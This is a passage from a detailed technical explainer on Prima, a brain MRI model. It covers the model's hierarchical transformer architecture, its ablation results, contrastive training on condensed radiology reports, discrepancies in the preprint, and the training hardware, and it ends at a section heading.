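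Zhao and colleagues retrained Prima on the same data and compared the models on 18,343 public brain studies. They also trained a plain vision transformer that took the same raw blocks as HLIP but computed attention across the whole study in every layer. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of each class's accuracy, with no classifier trained for the tasks. Random guessing would give 50% on the first four tasks and 20% on the last.

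| Task | Prima | Plain transformer | HLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke or healthy | 78.8% | 72.8% | 91.5% |
| Metastasis or healthy | 64.7% | 63.1% | 78.1% |
| Meningioma or healthy | 70.8% | 72.9% | 79.2% |
| Glioma or healthy | 89.3% | 93.4% | 89.2% |
| Choice among all five | 31.6% | 43.4% | 63.9% |

Raw blocks alone don't explain HLIP's lead over Prima on strokes and metastases, because the plain transformer also used them and did slightly worse than Prima on both. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lead to HLIP's arrangement of attention layers. Strokes and metastases can be small, so the lead would also be consistent with Prima's tokenizer losing fine detail, but Prima differs from the other two models in its text encoder, image preparation and initial parameter values as well.

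To isolate the tokenizer's effect, researchers would have to replace it and leave the rest of Prima unchanged. Lyu and colleagues came closest by replacing it with a two-dimensional network that encoded each slice and was trained together with the transformers. Prima outperformed this version, but limited GPU memory kept the replacement network relatively small.

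## Combining sequences into one representation of the study

After compression, an average study in UM-220K consists of about 14,500 volume tokens in 25 groups, one for each sequence. The diagnostic classifier needs a single embedding of fixed length, however many sequences the study has. Prima's sequence transformer condenses each group into 1,024 numbers, and its study transformer then combines the results into one embedding of 10,240 numbers for the whole study.

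### Position and plane

A volume token describes what a block contains but not where the block lies. Self-attention also ignores order, so without location data, shuffling the blocks of a scan would not change the embedding a transformer produces. The Michigan group therefore attaches 33 numbers to each token, lengthening it from 256 numbers to 289. Thirty of them encode the block's position in three dimensions, and the other three indicate the plane of the scan, for example (1, 0, 0) for axial.

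The position code uses sine and cosine waves of different lengths, evaluated at the block's coordinates. Short waves give neighboring blocks clearly different values, and long waves distinguish one end of the scan from the other.

These coordinates give positions in the image, not in the anatomy. The central block lies deep in the brain in a whole-head scan but might contain the pituitary gland in a close-up scan. Lyu and colleagues suspect this explains Prima's difficulty with protocols that show only part of the brain.

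The plane indicator restores information that shuffling the axes was meant to suppress in the tokenizer. The sequence transformer can still use this information because the plane determines the directions in which a scan shows fine detail.

### Why the model needs the name of the sequence

MRI brightness has no fixed scale, whereas in CT a given brightness value corresponds to roughly the same density on any scanner. The fluid in the ventricles, the chambers inside the brain, is dark on T1 and FLAIR images but bright on T2 images. Swollen brain tissue is bright on both T2 and FLAIR. A bright block could therefore be healthy fluid in one sequence and a sign of disease in another.

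Radiologists use the type of sequence to interpret brightness, and the group gave Prima the same information as the sequence's name, such as "Ax_T2_FLAIR". A small three-layer transformer, the *sequence name encoder*, converts the name into an embedding. Its tokens are single characters rather than words, which suits scanner labels because they are full of abbreviations, underscores and inconsistent capitals. "AX_T2" and "Ax_T2_FLAIR" share several characters, so the encoder can use the similarity even if one of the labels is rare.

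The group trained the name encoder before the rest of the model, using the CLIP objective to match each name to the volume tokens of its own sequence, so the encoder could learn what images with a given name usually look like. When Lyu and colleagues plotted the resulting embeddings, the names grouped by imaging plane and sequence type.

### The sequence transformer

The sequence transformer takes in the volume tokens left after background removal, the encoded name and 20 *register tokens*. Each register starts as a list of numbers that is the same for every scan, and the group trains these starting values with the rest of the network. Registers don't stand for any part of the image, but they take part in self-attention, so each layer can add information from the whole sequence to them.

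Lyu and colleagues cite Timothée Darcet and colleagues, who found that large vision transformers tended to store information about the whole image in the tokens of unimportant background patches. Adding registers gave the networks a separate place to store that information. Prima uses the registers as its output instead of discarding them at the end, as Darcet's group did.

The sequence transformer has 15 layers. Each layer has 16 attention heads, which calculate separate sets of weights, so one head could give most weight to nearby blocks while another compares the two halves of the brain. For each token *i*, a head computes a query *q<sub>i</sub>*, and for each token *j* a key *k<sub>j</sub>*. These are lists of 64 numbers. In standard attention, the weight of token *j* in the update of token *i* is:

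$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{64})}$$

The weights for each token add up to 1. A token whose key closely matches the query gets a large weight, and the others get small ones.

After the last layer, the group joins the 20 registers end to end and multiplies them by a matrix of trained weights to get 1,024 numbers. In the paper's notation, with small changes, the embedding of sequence *i* is:

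$$r_i = \mathrm{ViT}_{seq}\big(\text{20 registers},\; E_{sn}(sn_i),\; F(Z_i)\big)$$

Here *sn<sub>i</sub>* is the sequence's name, *E<sub>sn</sub>* is the name encoder, *Z<sub>i</sub>* is the set of volume tokens and *F* is the filter that removes the background. An average sequence has 570 tokens, or about 146,000 numbers excluding the position codes, so this step shrinks the data by a factor of roughly 140.

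The same network processes every sequence, whatever its contrast or plane. Separate networks for axial T1, sagittal T2 and so on would make the model much larger, and those for rare sequences would have few training examples. A shared network can use what it learns about the shape of the ventricles on T1 images when it processes a rare sequence, but its one set of weights has to handle very different kinds of image.

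### The study transformer

The study transformer is smaller, with four layers of eight heads. Its input consists of ten registers of its own, the encoded name of the study (such as "MRI BRAIN WITH AND WITHOUT CONTRAST") and one vector for each sequence, which a linear layer derives from the sequence's embedding:

$$v = \mathrm{ViT}_{st}\big(\text{10 registers},\; E_{stn}(stn),\; P(r_1), \dots, P(r_m)\big)$$

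*P* is the linear layer, *stn* is the study's name, *E<sub>stn</sub>* is the study name encoder and *m* is the number of sequences. Each of the ten registers ends up with 1,024 numbers. The group joins the registers without compressing them further to form the study embedding *v*, which has 10,240 numbers.

Lyu and colleagues don't describe any encoding of sequence order at this level. Without one, the study embedding doesn't depend on the order in which the scanner acquired the sequences. A study can also have any number of sequences. Zhao and colleagues counted between 1 and 162 scans per study in a Michigan dataset of almost the same size, and about three quarters of the studies had 17 or fewer.

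Prima first combines evidence from different sequences in the study transformer. To recognize an abscess, for example, it may need to match a bright ring on a T1 image with restricted water movement in the same place on a diffusion image. The sequence transformer processes the two images separately, and each is a single vector by the time the study transformer compares them. Prima therefore never compares a block of one sequence directly with the corresponding block of another, and it can establish that the two findings coincide only if each vector records where its finding is.

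One experiment gives indirect evidence that Prima uses the appropriate sequences. The group removed some of the images from the test studies and measured how much the AUROC fell for each diagnosis. Without T2 and FLAIR images, the diagnoses with the largest drops included viral encephalitis, large-vessel stroke and swelling, which all appear bright on those sequences. Without T1 images, they included meningioma, pituitary adenoma and metastasis, which radiologists usually look for on T1 images taken after contrast dye. But even the largest drops were only about three percentage points, so the remaining sequences evidently contain much of the same information. Diffusion images, for instance, are partly T2-weighted.

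### Gaps in the description

The paper describes the study name encoder inconsistently. In the text, it is a transformer with the same architecture as the sequence name encoder, but without the separate early training. In the pseudocode, it is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that processes text one step at a time and carries a summary forward. The choice probably has little effect on accuracy, because the study name contributes less than one percentage point.

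The main text also says that each sequence's registers go into the study transformer, which would mean 20 tokens per sequence. The methods section and the pseudocode, which are more detailed and probably correct, describe one vector per sequence. With 20 tokens per sequence, the study transformer would receive about 500 tokens from an average study instead of 25, and the model would discard less detail between the sequence and study levels.

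The two transformers together have 56.6 million parameters, not counting the tokenizer. The visual part of HLIP, the laboratory's later model, is a standard "base" vision transformer, which has about 86 million. Lyu and colleagues don't state how many numbers represent each token inside the sequence transformer, but it must be fewer than 1,024. With 1,024, the attention weights of the 15 layers alone would come to about 63 million parameters, more than the two transformers have in total.

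### How much computation the hierarchy saves

Self-attention on *n* tokens requires *n*² comparisons per layer. For an average study of 25 sequences with 570 tokens each, the two approaches compare as follows:

| | Calculation | Comparisons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Each sequence separately | 25 × 570² | 8.1 million |
| All sequences together | (25 × 570)² | 203 million |

The hierarchy reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of 25. If the sequences are equally long, the factor equals the number of sequences, so the reduction is greatest for examinations with the most sequences. The study transformer adds only about 1,300 comparisons per layer when it processes 25 sequence vectors, ten registers and the study's name.

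The total saving is smaller than 25-fold because a transformer also processes each token individually in every layer, and this work depends only on the number of tokens. Zhao and colleagues' formulas for memory traffic include such a term, which is the same for both approaches.

HLIP devotes more of its computation to comparisons between sequences than Prima does. Eight of its 12 layers limit attention to one scan at a time, but in the other four, every block can draw on every block of the study. With its training default of ten scans of 1,176 tokens each, HLIP makes about 40% as many comparisons as a model of the same depth that uses full attention throughout. The corresponding figure for Prima, on a study of 25 sequences, is about 4%.

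### Tests of the design

The group ran several ablations, experiments that remove or replace part of a model to measure that part's contribution. The table shows the average AUROC over the 52 diagnoses in the one-year test. None of the models used the patient's clinical history.

| Model | Average AUROC | Difference from Prima |
|---|---|---|
| Prima | 90.11% | |
| No sequence names | 89.88% | −0.23 |
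| No study name | 89.33% | −0.78 |
| Flat transformer | 85.55% | −4.56 |
| Plain transformer | 84.06% | −6.05 |
| 3D convolutional network | 79.36% | −10.75 |
| 2D convolutional network | 74.85% | −15.26 |

Lyu and colleagues write that they used ablations to optimize the design, but these figures come from the test year. If they chose the final design using these scores, the test was not fully independent of the model's development. The gaps between the architectures are probably too large for this to change their ranking. However, the paper gives no margins of error for the ablations, so the 0.23-point difference could be noise.

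#### Names

The sequence names matter less than one would expect from the argument about brightness, probably in part because the type of sequence is usually clear from the image itself. If the ventricles are bright, for example, the image is probably T2-weighted. HLIP also does well without any sequence names.

Prima's training may be another reason. The group sometimes replaced a sequence's name with "unk", for "unknown", so the network had to learn to work without it. For the ablation, they replaced all the names with "unk", apparently in the model they had already trained. This measures how well Prima works when names are missing, which is useful to know for hospitals that label their scans differently, but it doesn't measure how well a model trained without names would do.

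The study name made more difference. It may be a clue to why the doctor ordered the scan, since a pituitary gland examination suggests that the doctor suspected a pituitary disorder. The group's list of training variations doesn't include removing the study name, so Prima may also have been trained less without it.

#### Flat and plain transformers

The flat transformer, the most direct test of the hierarchy, replaced both levels with one 15-layer network that took in all the volume tokens of a study at once. The group added a code to each token for its sequence and kept the names of the sequences and the study. The flat transformer could compare any two blocks directly, but its AUROC was 4.56 points lower than Prima's.

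The plain transformer had the same architecture as the flat one but did not use the names, the random removal of tokens and sequences during training, or the patient discrimination loss, an extra objective that makes sequences from the same study have similar embeddings. It scored another 1.49 points lower. Lyu and colleagues report that it overfitted, which they attribute to its lack of built-in knowledge about the structure of a study. But random removal of input is a standard protection against overfitting, so the experiment can't separate their explanation from the effect of leaving it out.

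It is also unclear how closely the flat transformer's training matched Prima's, because the Prima preprint doesn't give the batch sizes or training times of the alternative models. Both models had the same data and objectives, but the flat model needs much more computation and memory per study. With the same time and hardware, it would have processed fewer studies or used smaller batches. Zhao and colleagues found that larger batches improved contrastive training on medical scans.

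Prima had no such lead over a transformer that used full attention across the study when Zhao's group tested both on public scans. The two were almost equal at telling four diseases from healthy brains, with an average balanced accuracy of 75.9% for Prima and 75.6% for the other model. The full-attention transformer was slightly better at distinguishing three types of tumor (45.7% against 42.8%) and clearly better at choosing among all five classes. It had two advantages over the flat transformer in the Prima paper, because it used raw blocks instead of compressed tokens and started from parameters that other researchers had trained on photographs. Prima's lead over the flat transformer may therefore depend on how the Michigan group trained that model.

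Some of Zhao's figures also need caution. The researchers repeated the test on a subset with the same number of healthy studies and 1,000 of the 1,141 meningioma studies. Prima's balanced accuracy for meningioma rose from 70.8% to 87.7%, while the full-attention transformer's fell from 72.9% to 58.2%. If the models and the healthy scans were the same, leaving out 141 cases could change either score by at most about six points, so something else must have differed between the runs. The five-class scores hardly changed, which makes them the more reliable part of the comparison.

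HLIP did far better than both on that task, so a hierarchy can help a lot. In the HLIP experiments, four layers of attention across the study worked better than none or 12, and spreading the four through the network worked better than placing them all at the end. Zhao and colleagues explain the benefit of spreading them by the different levels of detail that a network represents at different depths. Prima combines its sequences only at the end, after reducing each to one vector, so exchanging information between sequences earlier might improve it, though nobody has tested that change in Prima.

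#### Convolutional networks

The 2D convolutional model replaced the tokenizer with a ResNet, a common image-recognition network, which encoded each slice and passed the results to the same two transformers. The 3D model replaced both the tokenizer and the sequence transformer with a single convolutional network, which encoded each sequence and passed the result to the study transformer.

These models had the lowest scores, but the comparison is weak because GPU memory kept the convolutional networks small. The group trained them together with the transformers, so each training step had to keep the intermediate results for all the slices of a study in memory, whereas Prima worked from saved tokens. The experiment supports the tokenizer as a practical way to train with limited memory but doesn't show that transformers are better than convolutional networks for brain MRI.

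Another result in the same paper suggests that encoding slices separately is not the main problem. The group used BLIP-2, a model trained on ordinary pictures and text, to embed every slice in a study, then averaged the embeddings. A classifier trained on these averages reached 88.02%, over 13 points higher than the 2D convolutional model and higher than any other alternative architecture in the ablations. BLIP-2's image network was large and already trained, while the convolutional network was small and had to be trained within the memory limit.

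The best convolutional networks outperformed every transformer in two 2025 competitions for brain MRI models that learn from unlabeled scans, according to *From 100,000+ images to winning the first brain MRI foundation model challenges* (2026). This makes it less likely that convolution itself caused the 11- and 15-point deficits in Michigan, but it doesn't show which architecture would be best for Prima's task, because the entrants did not train their models by matching whole studies to radiology reports.

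## Learning from radiology reports

The sequence and study transformers start with untrained parameters, so the study embedding initially reflects nothing about disease. Hollon's group trained them with contrastive learning to match each study with its own radiology report. The usual method is to have experts label each scan, then adjust the network until its predictions match the labels.

A label records the answer to one question chosen in advance, such as whether a scan shows a metastasis. A report also gives the metastasis's location and the radiologist's other findings. The group first uses GPT-4's labels for the 52 diagnoses when it trains the classifier.

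This method had already worked for chest X-rays. Zhao and colleagues cite models trained on about 500,000 X-rays with reports. One of these models matched human experts on several diagnoses. Progress on three-dimensional scans was slower, partly because radiologists had to pick a representative scan or slice from each study by hand. CT-CLIP, an earlier model for chest CT, was trained on 20,000 pairs of scans and reports, less than a tenth as many as UM-220K contains.

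### Condensing the reports

Many reports contain incidental details, such as the strength of the scanner's magnet, that would help a model match them to scans. A network that could distinguish a 1.5-tesla image from a 3-tesla one could rule out many wrong reports without detecting any lesions. A radiologist's favorite phrases could also help the model match reports to scans if that radiologist mostly reads scans from one machine.

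The Michigan group therefore had GPT-3.5 condense each report to a list of findings. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the steps with the report of a 73-year-old man whose lung cancer had spread to his brain:

1. **Summarize the report as a numbered list.** This produced six entries, including a stable metastasis in the cerebellum and the absence of bleeding.
2. **Remove normal findings.** Two entries disappeared. One described the normal junction of the skull and spine, and the other listed problems that the radiologist had looked for and not found.
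3. **Remove comparisons and sizes.** The "stable" metastasis became simply a metastasis, and the "small" cysts in the sinuses became cysts.

The final list has four entries: the metastasis, age-appropriate loss of brain volume, chronic damage from diseased small vessels, and the sinus cysts. It shortens the original report from about 270 words to 20, leaving out the scanner settings, the contrast agent and the patient's cancer history.

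Removing comparisons makes sense because Prima receives one study at a time and can't detect whether a tumor has grown since the last one. Removing sizes is harder to justify, since a tumor's size is visible in the scan. Lyu and colleagues don't explain this choice, but exact measurements might have made it easier for the model to memorize individual reports.

### Full reports and expert summaries

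The group also trained a version of Prima on the full reports. Its average AUROC in the test year was 87.54%, compared with 90.11% for the version trained on summaries. This 2.57-point gap is larger than the effect of removing the sequence names or the study name, though the paper gives no margin of error for it. Lyu and colleagues report that the model trained on full reports overfitted, using details unrelated to diagnosis to match reports to scans. In the February 2025 version of the paper, they wrote that it suffered "heavily" from overfitting.

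They also compared the embeddings of full and summarized reports for four diagnoses, including glioma and Chiari malformation. Summaries with the same diagnosis clustered more tightly than the full reports did. This is partly expected, because the summaries are short lists made up mostly of disease names.

The group tested whether GPT-3.5's summaries were as suitable as a specialist's by comparing the two on 100 studies from the test year. They measured how closely Prima's embedding of each scan matched the embedding of its summary, and how often the correct match ranked first.

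| | GPT-3.5 summaries | Expert summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Average match score | 0.599 | 0.593 |
| Correct scan ranked first | 55% | 53% |
| Correct summary ranked first | 55% | 55% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. For the match score, P was 0.62, which means a gap at least this large would occur 62% of the time if the two kinds of summary matched equally well on average. For the rankings, P was above 0.80.

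Prima did about as well with an expert's wording as with GPT-3.5's, which makes it less likely that Prima learned to recognize some quirk of GPT-3.5's wording. But 100 studies are too few to rule out a difference of several percentage points in the rankings. These studies also seem to have been easier than average, because Prima ranked the correct match first only about a third of the time in random groups of 100 test studies.

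The comparison also doesn't measure whether the summaries are complete. A summary that mentions a large tumor but omits a small aneurysm could still match its scan better than any other summary in the group. To measure completeness, radiologists would have to check a sample of the summaries against the original reports and count the missing findings.

### The text encoder

A second network, the text encoder, turns each list into an embedding. The group used GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and first trained it to predict the next word in Michigan's radiology reports. It learned radiology vocabulary this way before learning to match text with scans.

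The group measured this training by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model always predicts the next word with certainty. Training on all the reports gave a lower perplexity than training on 10% or 1% of them, and the value approached 1. Radiology reports are evidently very formulaic, which is another reason to condense them.

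Pre-training GPT-2 on the reports made the later matching of scans and text more efficient. The group also found it "essential" to keep updating GPT-2 during matching instead of freezing it. Matching "glioblastoma" and "high-grade glioma" to similar scans requires the model to give the two terms similar embeddings, which next-word prediction doesn't require.

One linear layer then reduces the study embedding from 10,240 numbers to 128, and another converts GPT-2's output to 128 numbers. This lets the model compare a scan directly with a piece of text.

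### The CLIP objective

For this comparison, Prima uses cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings and ignores their lengths. The similarity is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Training proceeds in batches of *k* studies and their *k* reports. For each study, the model converts its similarities to all the reports into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss is small if the correct report has a high probability:

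$$L_{M} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \frac{\exp\big(s \cdot \mathrm{sim}(m_i, t_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp\big(s \cdot \mathrm{sim}(m_i, t_j)\big)}$$

Here *m<sub>i</sub>* is the 128-number embedding of study *i*, *t<sub>i</sub>* is the embedding of its summarized report, and "sim" is cosine similarity. The factor *s* controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Lyu and colleagues write it as exp(*τ*), where *τ* is a learned temperature parameter.

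A second loss works in the other direction. It starts from each report and compares all the studies:

$$L_{R} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \frac{\exp\big(s \cdot \mathrm{sim}(m_i, t_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp\big(s \cdot \mathrm{sim}(m_j, t_i)\big)}$$

The CLIP loss in the paper's main formula is the sum, *L<sub>M</sub>* + *L<sub>R</sub>*.

#### A batch of three

Suppose a batch contains a stroke, a tumor and an abscess, and the similarities are as follows. The correct pairs are on the diagonal.

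| | Stroke report | Tumor report | Abscess report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stroke scan** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Tumor scan** | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **Abscess scan** | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The model rates the tumor scan as almost as similar to the abscess report as to its own. When *s* is 10, the tumor scan's similarities become 3, 6 and 5, and their exponentials are about 20, 403 and 148. The correct report's share of the total is 403/572, or 70.5%, and the negative logarithm of that share is 0.349.

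The same calculation for every row and column gives:

| Correct pair | Scan to report | Loss | Report to scan | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 99.7% | 0.003 | 99.2% | 0.008 |
| Tumor | 70.5% | 0.349 | 86.7% | 0.143 |
| Abscess | 95.0% | 0.051 | 87.9% | 0.129 |
| **Average** | | **0.134** | | **0.093** |

The two averages sum to 0.227. Most of this comes from the confusion between the tumor and the abscess, so training would mainly correct that confusion. If an update raised the tumor scan's similarity to its own report from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowered its similarity to the abscess report from 0.5 to 0.4, the probability of the correct report would rise from 70.5% to 93.6%.

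Given the abscess scan, the model assigns a 95.0% probability to the correct report. Given the abscess report, it assigns a lower probability to the correct scan, because the tumor scan is also a fairly good match.

Larger batches make the task harder and more instructive because they are more likely to contain similar cases that the model has to tell apart. Zhao and colleagues consider batches of about 48 too small for this kind of training and used 256 for HLIP. The Prima preprint doesn't give a batch size.

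The objective is also flawed because it treats each patient's report as wrong for every other patient in the batch, even when two patients have similar tumors. The model can still tell the two apart by the tumor's location or by other findings, which may teach it useful detail. But if their reports list almost the same findings, training penalizes the model for correctly treating the two cases as similar.

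### Too many normal scans

This flaw matters most for normal scans, which make up about 40% of the training studies. Summarization makes their reports even more alike because it removes the normal findings that fill them.

If 40 of the 100 studies in a batch had identical normal reports, the best a model could do for a normal scan would be to divide the probability equally among those 40, giving the correct report 2.5%. The loss for each normal scan would be at least ln 40, or about 3.7. If the reports differed only slightly, the model could lower this loss by linking small differences in wording to incidental features of the images.

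The group therefore included each abnormal study four times as often as each normal one during this stage. For every 100 studies in the archive, 40 are normal and 60 abnormal, so the training set effectively has 40 normal and 240 abnormal ones. This lowers the normal share from 40% to about 14%.

| | Original mix | After upsampling |
|---|---|---|
| Normal studies in a batch of 100 | 40 | 14 |
| Best possible probability for a normal scan's report | 2.5% | 7.1% |
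| Minimum loss, averaged over the batch | 1.48 | 0.37 |

In the last row, all normal reports count as identical and all abnormal ones as distinct. In practice, many abnormal reports are also alike. For example, damage from small-vessel disease is common in older patients and may be the only entry on a list. Upsampling does not remove these duplicates.

Lyu and colleagues say upsampling makes training more efficient, but they don't report a version of Prima trained without it. The four copies of each abnormal study contain no new information and give the network more opportunity to memorize that study, though randomly removing parts of the input makes the copies less alike.

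### The patient discrimination objective

The CLIP objective uses only the final embedding of the whole study, so the sequence transformer, one level lower, learns from it only through the study transformer. The group added a second objective that trains the sequence transformer directly.

All the sequences in a study show the same head, with the same ventricles, skull shape and lesions. The patient discrimination objective trains the model to give sequences from the same study similar embeddings and sequences from different studies dissimilar ones. It needs no text, because the archive already records which sequences belong together.

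A small two-layer network first converts each sequence embedding to a new vector, *u*. For a sequence *a* that belongs to study *S*, the loss compares its similarity to the sequences of its own study with its similarity to all the sequences in the batch, *B*:

$$\ell_a = -\log \frac{\sum_{b \in S} \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(u_a, u_b)/\tau_p\big)}{\sum_{b \in B} \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(u_a, u_b)/\tau_p\big)}$$

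The patient discrimination loss, *L<sub>pd</sub>*, averages these values within each study and then across studies, so each study has equal weight however many sequences it has. The temperature *τ<sub>p</sub>* is a learned parameter that starts at 0.1.

The complete objective is:

$$L = L_{M} + L_{R} + 0.03\,L_{pd}$$

Keeping the second objective's weight low helps preserve useful differences between sequences. A fresh stroke may be bright on a diffusion image and invisible on a T1 image, so embeddings that were too similar would lose the information that makes the diffusion image useful. The extra two-layer network also helps because it can discard such differences while the sequence embedding retains them.

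With this objective, Prima learned to match scans and reports more than five times as fast as without it. The group measured this by how often the correct match was among the model's top five on 254 studies held out from the training data. Lyu and colleagues don't give a diagnostic AUROC for a model trained without the objective, so it is unclear whether the objective made the finished model more accurate or only shortened its training.

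The model could also satisfy the objective without learning much about anatomy or disease. Sequences from one examination often share head tilt and scanner characteristics, and either would help the model identify them as coming from the same examination. The CLIP objective limits this risk because such features rarely help predict a list of findings.

### Varying the training examples

The group altered the scans and lists at random during training, a technique called augmentation. Lyu and colleagues list five alterations but don't give their frequency or explain each one. The likely purposes are:

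| Alteration | What it probably prevents |
|---|---|
| Shuffling the entries in a summarized report | Treating the same findings in a different order as a different report |
| Removing some volume tokens | Relying on a few blocks to recognize a study |
| Replacing sequence names with "unk" | Failing when a name is missing or unfamiliar |
| Changing the threshold for removing background | Depending on exactly which blocks at the edge of the head remain |
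| Removing whole sequences | Depending on one type of image, or guessing the disease from the set of sequences |

Shuffling the entries matters because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so their order can change the embedding. But radiologists often put the most important finding first, and shuffling discards that information.

The set of sequences in a study, like the study's name, can be a clue to what the doctor suspected, and a model can use that clue as a shortcut instead of relying on what the images show. Summarization can't counter this shortcut, but removing whole sequences at random makes the clue less reliable, which encourages reliance on the images. Some of the shortcut remains because Prima still receives the study's name.

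Removing volume tokens may remove the block that contains the lesion, in which case the list describes something that is no longer in the input. This should mainly affect small lesions, since most large ones extend over several blocks or appear in several sequences. Zhao and colleagues accepted a similar risk with HLIP, removing 25% of the blocks to speed up training and reduce overfitting.

### Details to check against the code

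Some details of the training objective are uncertain because the preprint's formulas and pseudocode disagree.

| | Formulas | Pseudocode |
|---|---|---|
| Two directions of the CLIP loss | Added | Averaged |
| Patient discrimination loss | Averaged over studies | Added over studies |
| A sequence's similarity to itself | Included | Suppressed |
| Comparison of scan and report | Cosine similarity | Inner product, with no normalization shown |

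Averaging the two CLIP terms halves their contribution, which doubles the relative weight of the patient discrimination loss. Summing that loss over the studies multiplies it by the batch size. With 50 studies in a batch, the two differences together would give the patient discrimination loss 100 times the relative weight it has in the formulas. The effect of the 0.03 weight therefore depends on which version the group used.

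The loss also depends on whether it includes each sequence's similarity to itself. Suppose a batch has two studies with two sequences each. The similarity is 0.5 between sequences of the same study and 0.3 between sequences of different studies, and *τ<sub>p</sub>* is 0.1. Self-similarity is always 1, so it adds exp(10), or about 22,000, to both the top and the bottom of the fraction. The other terms total less than 200, so the loss is only 0.002, which leaves the model almost nothing to learn. Without self-similarity, the loss is 0.24. The pseudocode's version is more sensible and fits the reported speed-up better.

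The starting value of the CLIP temperature is also puzzling. Lyu and colleagues write that *τ* started at 0.07, but both the formulas and the pseudocode multiply the similarities by exp(*τ*), which would make the initial factor about 1.07. OpenAI's original CLIP also started with a temperature of 0.07 but divided the similarities by it, which is the same as multiplying them by about 14.3.

In the batch of three, a factor of 1.07 would give the tumor scan's correct report a probability of 38%, barely above the 33% of a random guess. A factor of 14.3 would give 80%. The difference is greater in large batches. Even if a model gave the correct report a similarity of 1 and 255 others a similarity of 0, a factor of 1.07 would give the correct report a probability of only about 1%.

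The group may have followed OpenAI's method but described it loosely. If the factor did start at 1.07, training could have raised it, since *τ* was adjustable. The pseudocode also omits normalization, and without it the inner products of long vectors can be much larger than 1 and would need a smaller factor.

The released training code should settle these questions. The pseudocode is weaker evidence because it uses two names for the same variable and wouldn't run as printed.

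### Findings that give no training signal

Prima learns from the listed findings, so the CLIP objective does not train it to detect a finding in a scan if the radiologist left it out of the report or GPT-3.5 left it off the list.

An omission can even train the model incorrectly. Suppose a patient has an old, tiny stroke that the radiologist didn't mention, and another report in the batch lists a tiny stroke. The objective treats that report as a mismatch and pushes the scan's embedding away from it. For a finding that radiologists usually leave out, such errors could outnumber the correct examples.

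The sample report shows how summarization loses more information. The radiologist noted swollen tissue in the ethmoid sinuses, between the eyes, and cysts in the maxillary sinuses, in the cheeks. GPT-3.5 mentioned the cysts but left out the swelling and the description of how the metastasis looked, including its patchy uptake of contrast dye. These omissions probably don't matter for a patient with brain metastases, but the paper doesn't report how often GPT-3.5 leaves out something important.

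With sizes removed, a 5-millimeter tumor and a 5-centimeter tumor can produce the same entry, so the text does little to train the model to distinguish them. Some information about size remains indirectly, because a large tumor often comes with other findings, such as swelling or a shift of the brain to one side.

Removing normal findings also makes the lists ambiguous. In a full report, "no hemorrhage" means that the radiologist looked for bleeding and found none. If the condensed list doesn't mention hemorrhage, the radiologist may have looked and found none, or the radiologist or GPT-3.5 may have left it out.

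A model can still represent things that the reports don't mention. Lyu and colleagues trained a small network to estimate patients' ages from Prima's embeddings, and its average error was 5.6 years. They say the summaries contain no information about age, but their own example describes a loss of brain volume as "age-appropriate". Matching that phrase to a scan is easier if the model can estimate the patient's age from the image. The patient discrimination objective may contribute too, since age affects the shape of the brain in every sequence.

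Such information reaches the embedding only if it helps with one of the two objectives. *Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models* (Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) introduces NeuroVFM, which learns to represent scans without reports and so does not depend on radiologists' choices.

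## The training run: hardware, duration and the effect of more data

The final version of Prima took about 50 days to train on one computer with eight graphics processors (GPUs). Lyu and colleagues give times for three of the five stages:

| Stage | What the group trained | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | VQ-VAE tokenizer | Not reported |
| Report language | GPT-2, to predict the next word | About 1 day |
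| Sequence names | Sequence name encoder | About 1 day |
| Matching scans with reports | Sequence and study transformers, with GPT-2 | About 50 days |
| Diagnosis | Classifier | Not reported |

The 50 days probably cover only the matching stage, because the researchers' plot of performance over time has an axis labeled "Days of CLIP training" that runs to 50. But they also say the 50 days were spent "to train our final Prima model from scratch", which could mean all the stages together.

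The tokenizer's published loss curves extend to about 40,000 steps, but the paper doesn't give the time per step. The classifier must have taken much less compute to train than the transformers, because its input is a single embedding per study. At two bytes per number, the embeddings of all 221,147 studies take up about 4.5 gigabytes and would fit in one GPU's memory.

The 50-day run on eight GPUs used 9,600 GPU-hours, and the two one-day stages added at most 384. If a GPU cost $1 to $2 an hour to rent, the 50-day run would cost roughly $10,000 to $20,000. This estimate excludes the tokenizer, the designs the group tried and rejected, and the OpenAI models that condensed and labeled the reports.

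### The machines

The group used six nodes, or individual computers, in the Armis2 cluster. Each node has eight NVIDIA L40S GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory apiece, 64 processor cores and 503 gigabytes of main memory. Armis2 is the university's only high-performance cluster that aligns with HIPAA privacy standards, according to the University of Michigan's *Armis2 HPC Cluster Features & Benefits*, so the group could not simply move patients' scans to a larger one.

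The University of Michigan's *Advanced Research Computing (ARC)* explains that researchers can buy hardware for a university cluster and either keep it for their own use or add it to a shared pool. Lyu's group doesn't say how it obtained its six nodes. The arrangement matters to anyone who wants to repeat the work, because seven weeks of uninterrupted use may be hard to get on a shared machine.

Each model trained on a single node, with every batch of studies divided among the node's eight GPUs. The CLIP objective compares every study in a batch with every report in that batch, so the GPUs have to pool their embeddings at each step. Using one node avoids sending the embeddings between computers.

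The group could train alternative models on the other nodes at the same time. The paper includes at least 11: four other architectures, three models trained on less data, two variants of the text encoder, one model trained on full reports and one without the patient discrimination objective. If each had taken 50 days, all 12 models, including Prima, would have needed 600 days on one node or 100 days on six. Some runs were probably much shorter, since the curves for the text encoder and patient discrimination experiments stop at 50,000 and 70,000 steps, while the main plot of the effect of more data extends to 250,000.

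### Did the training take a year?

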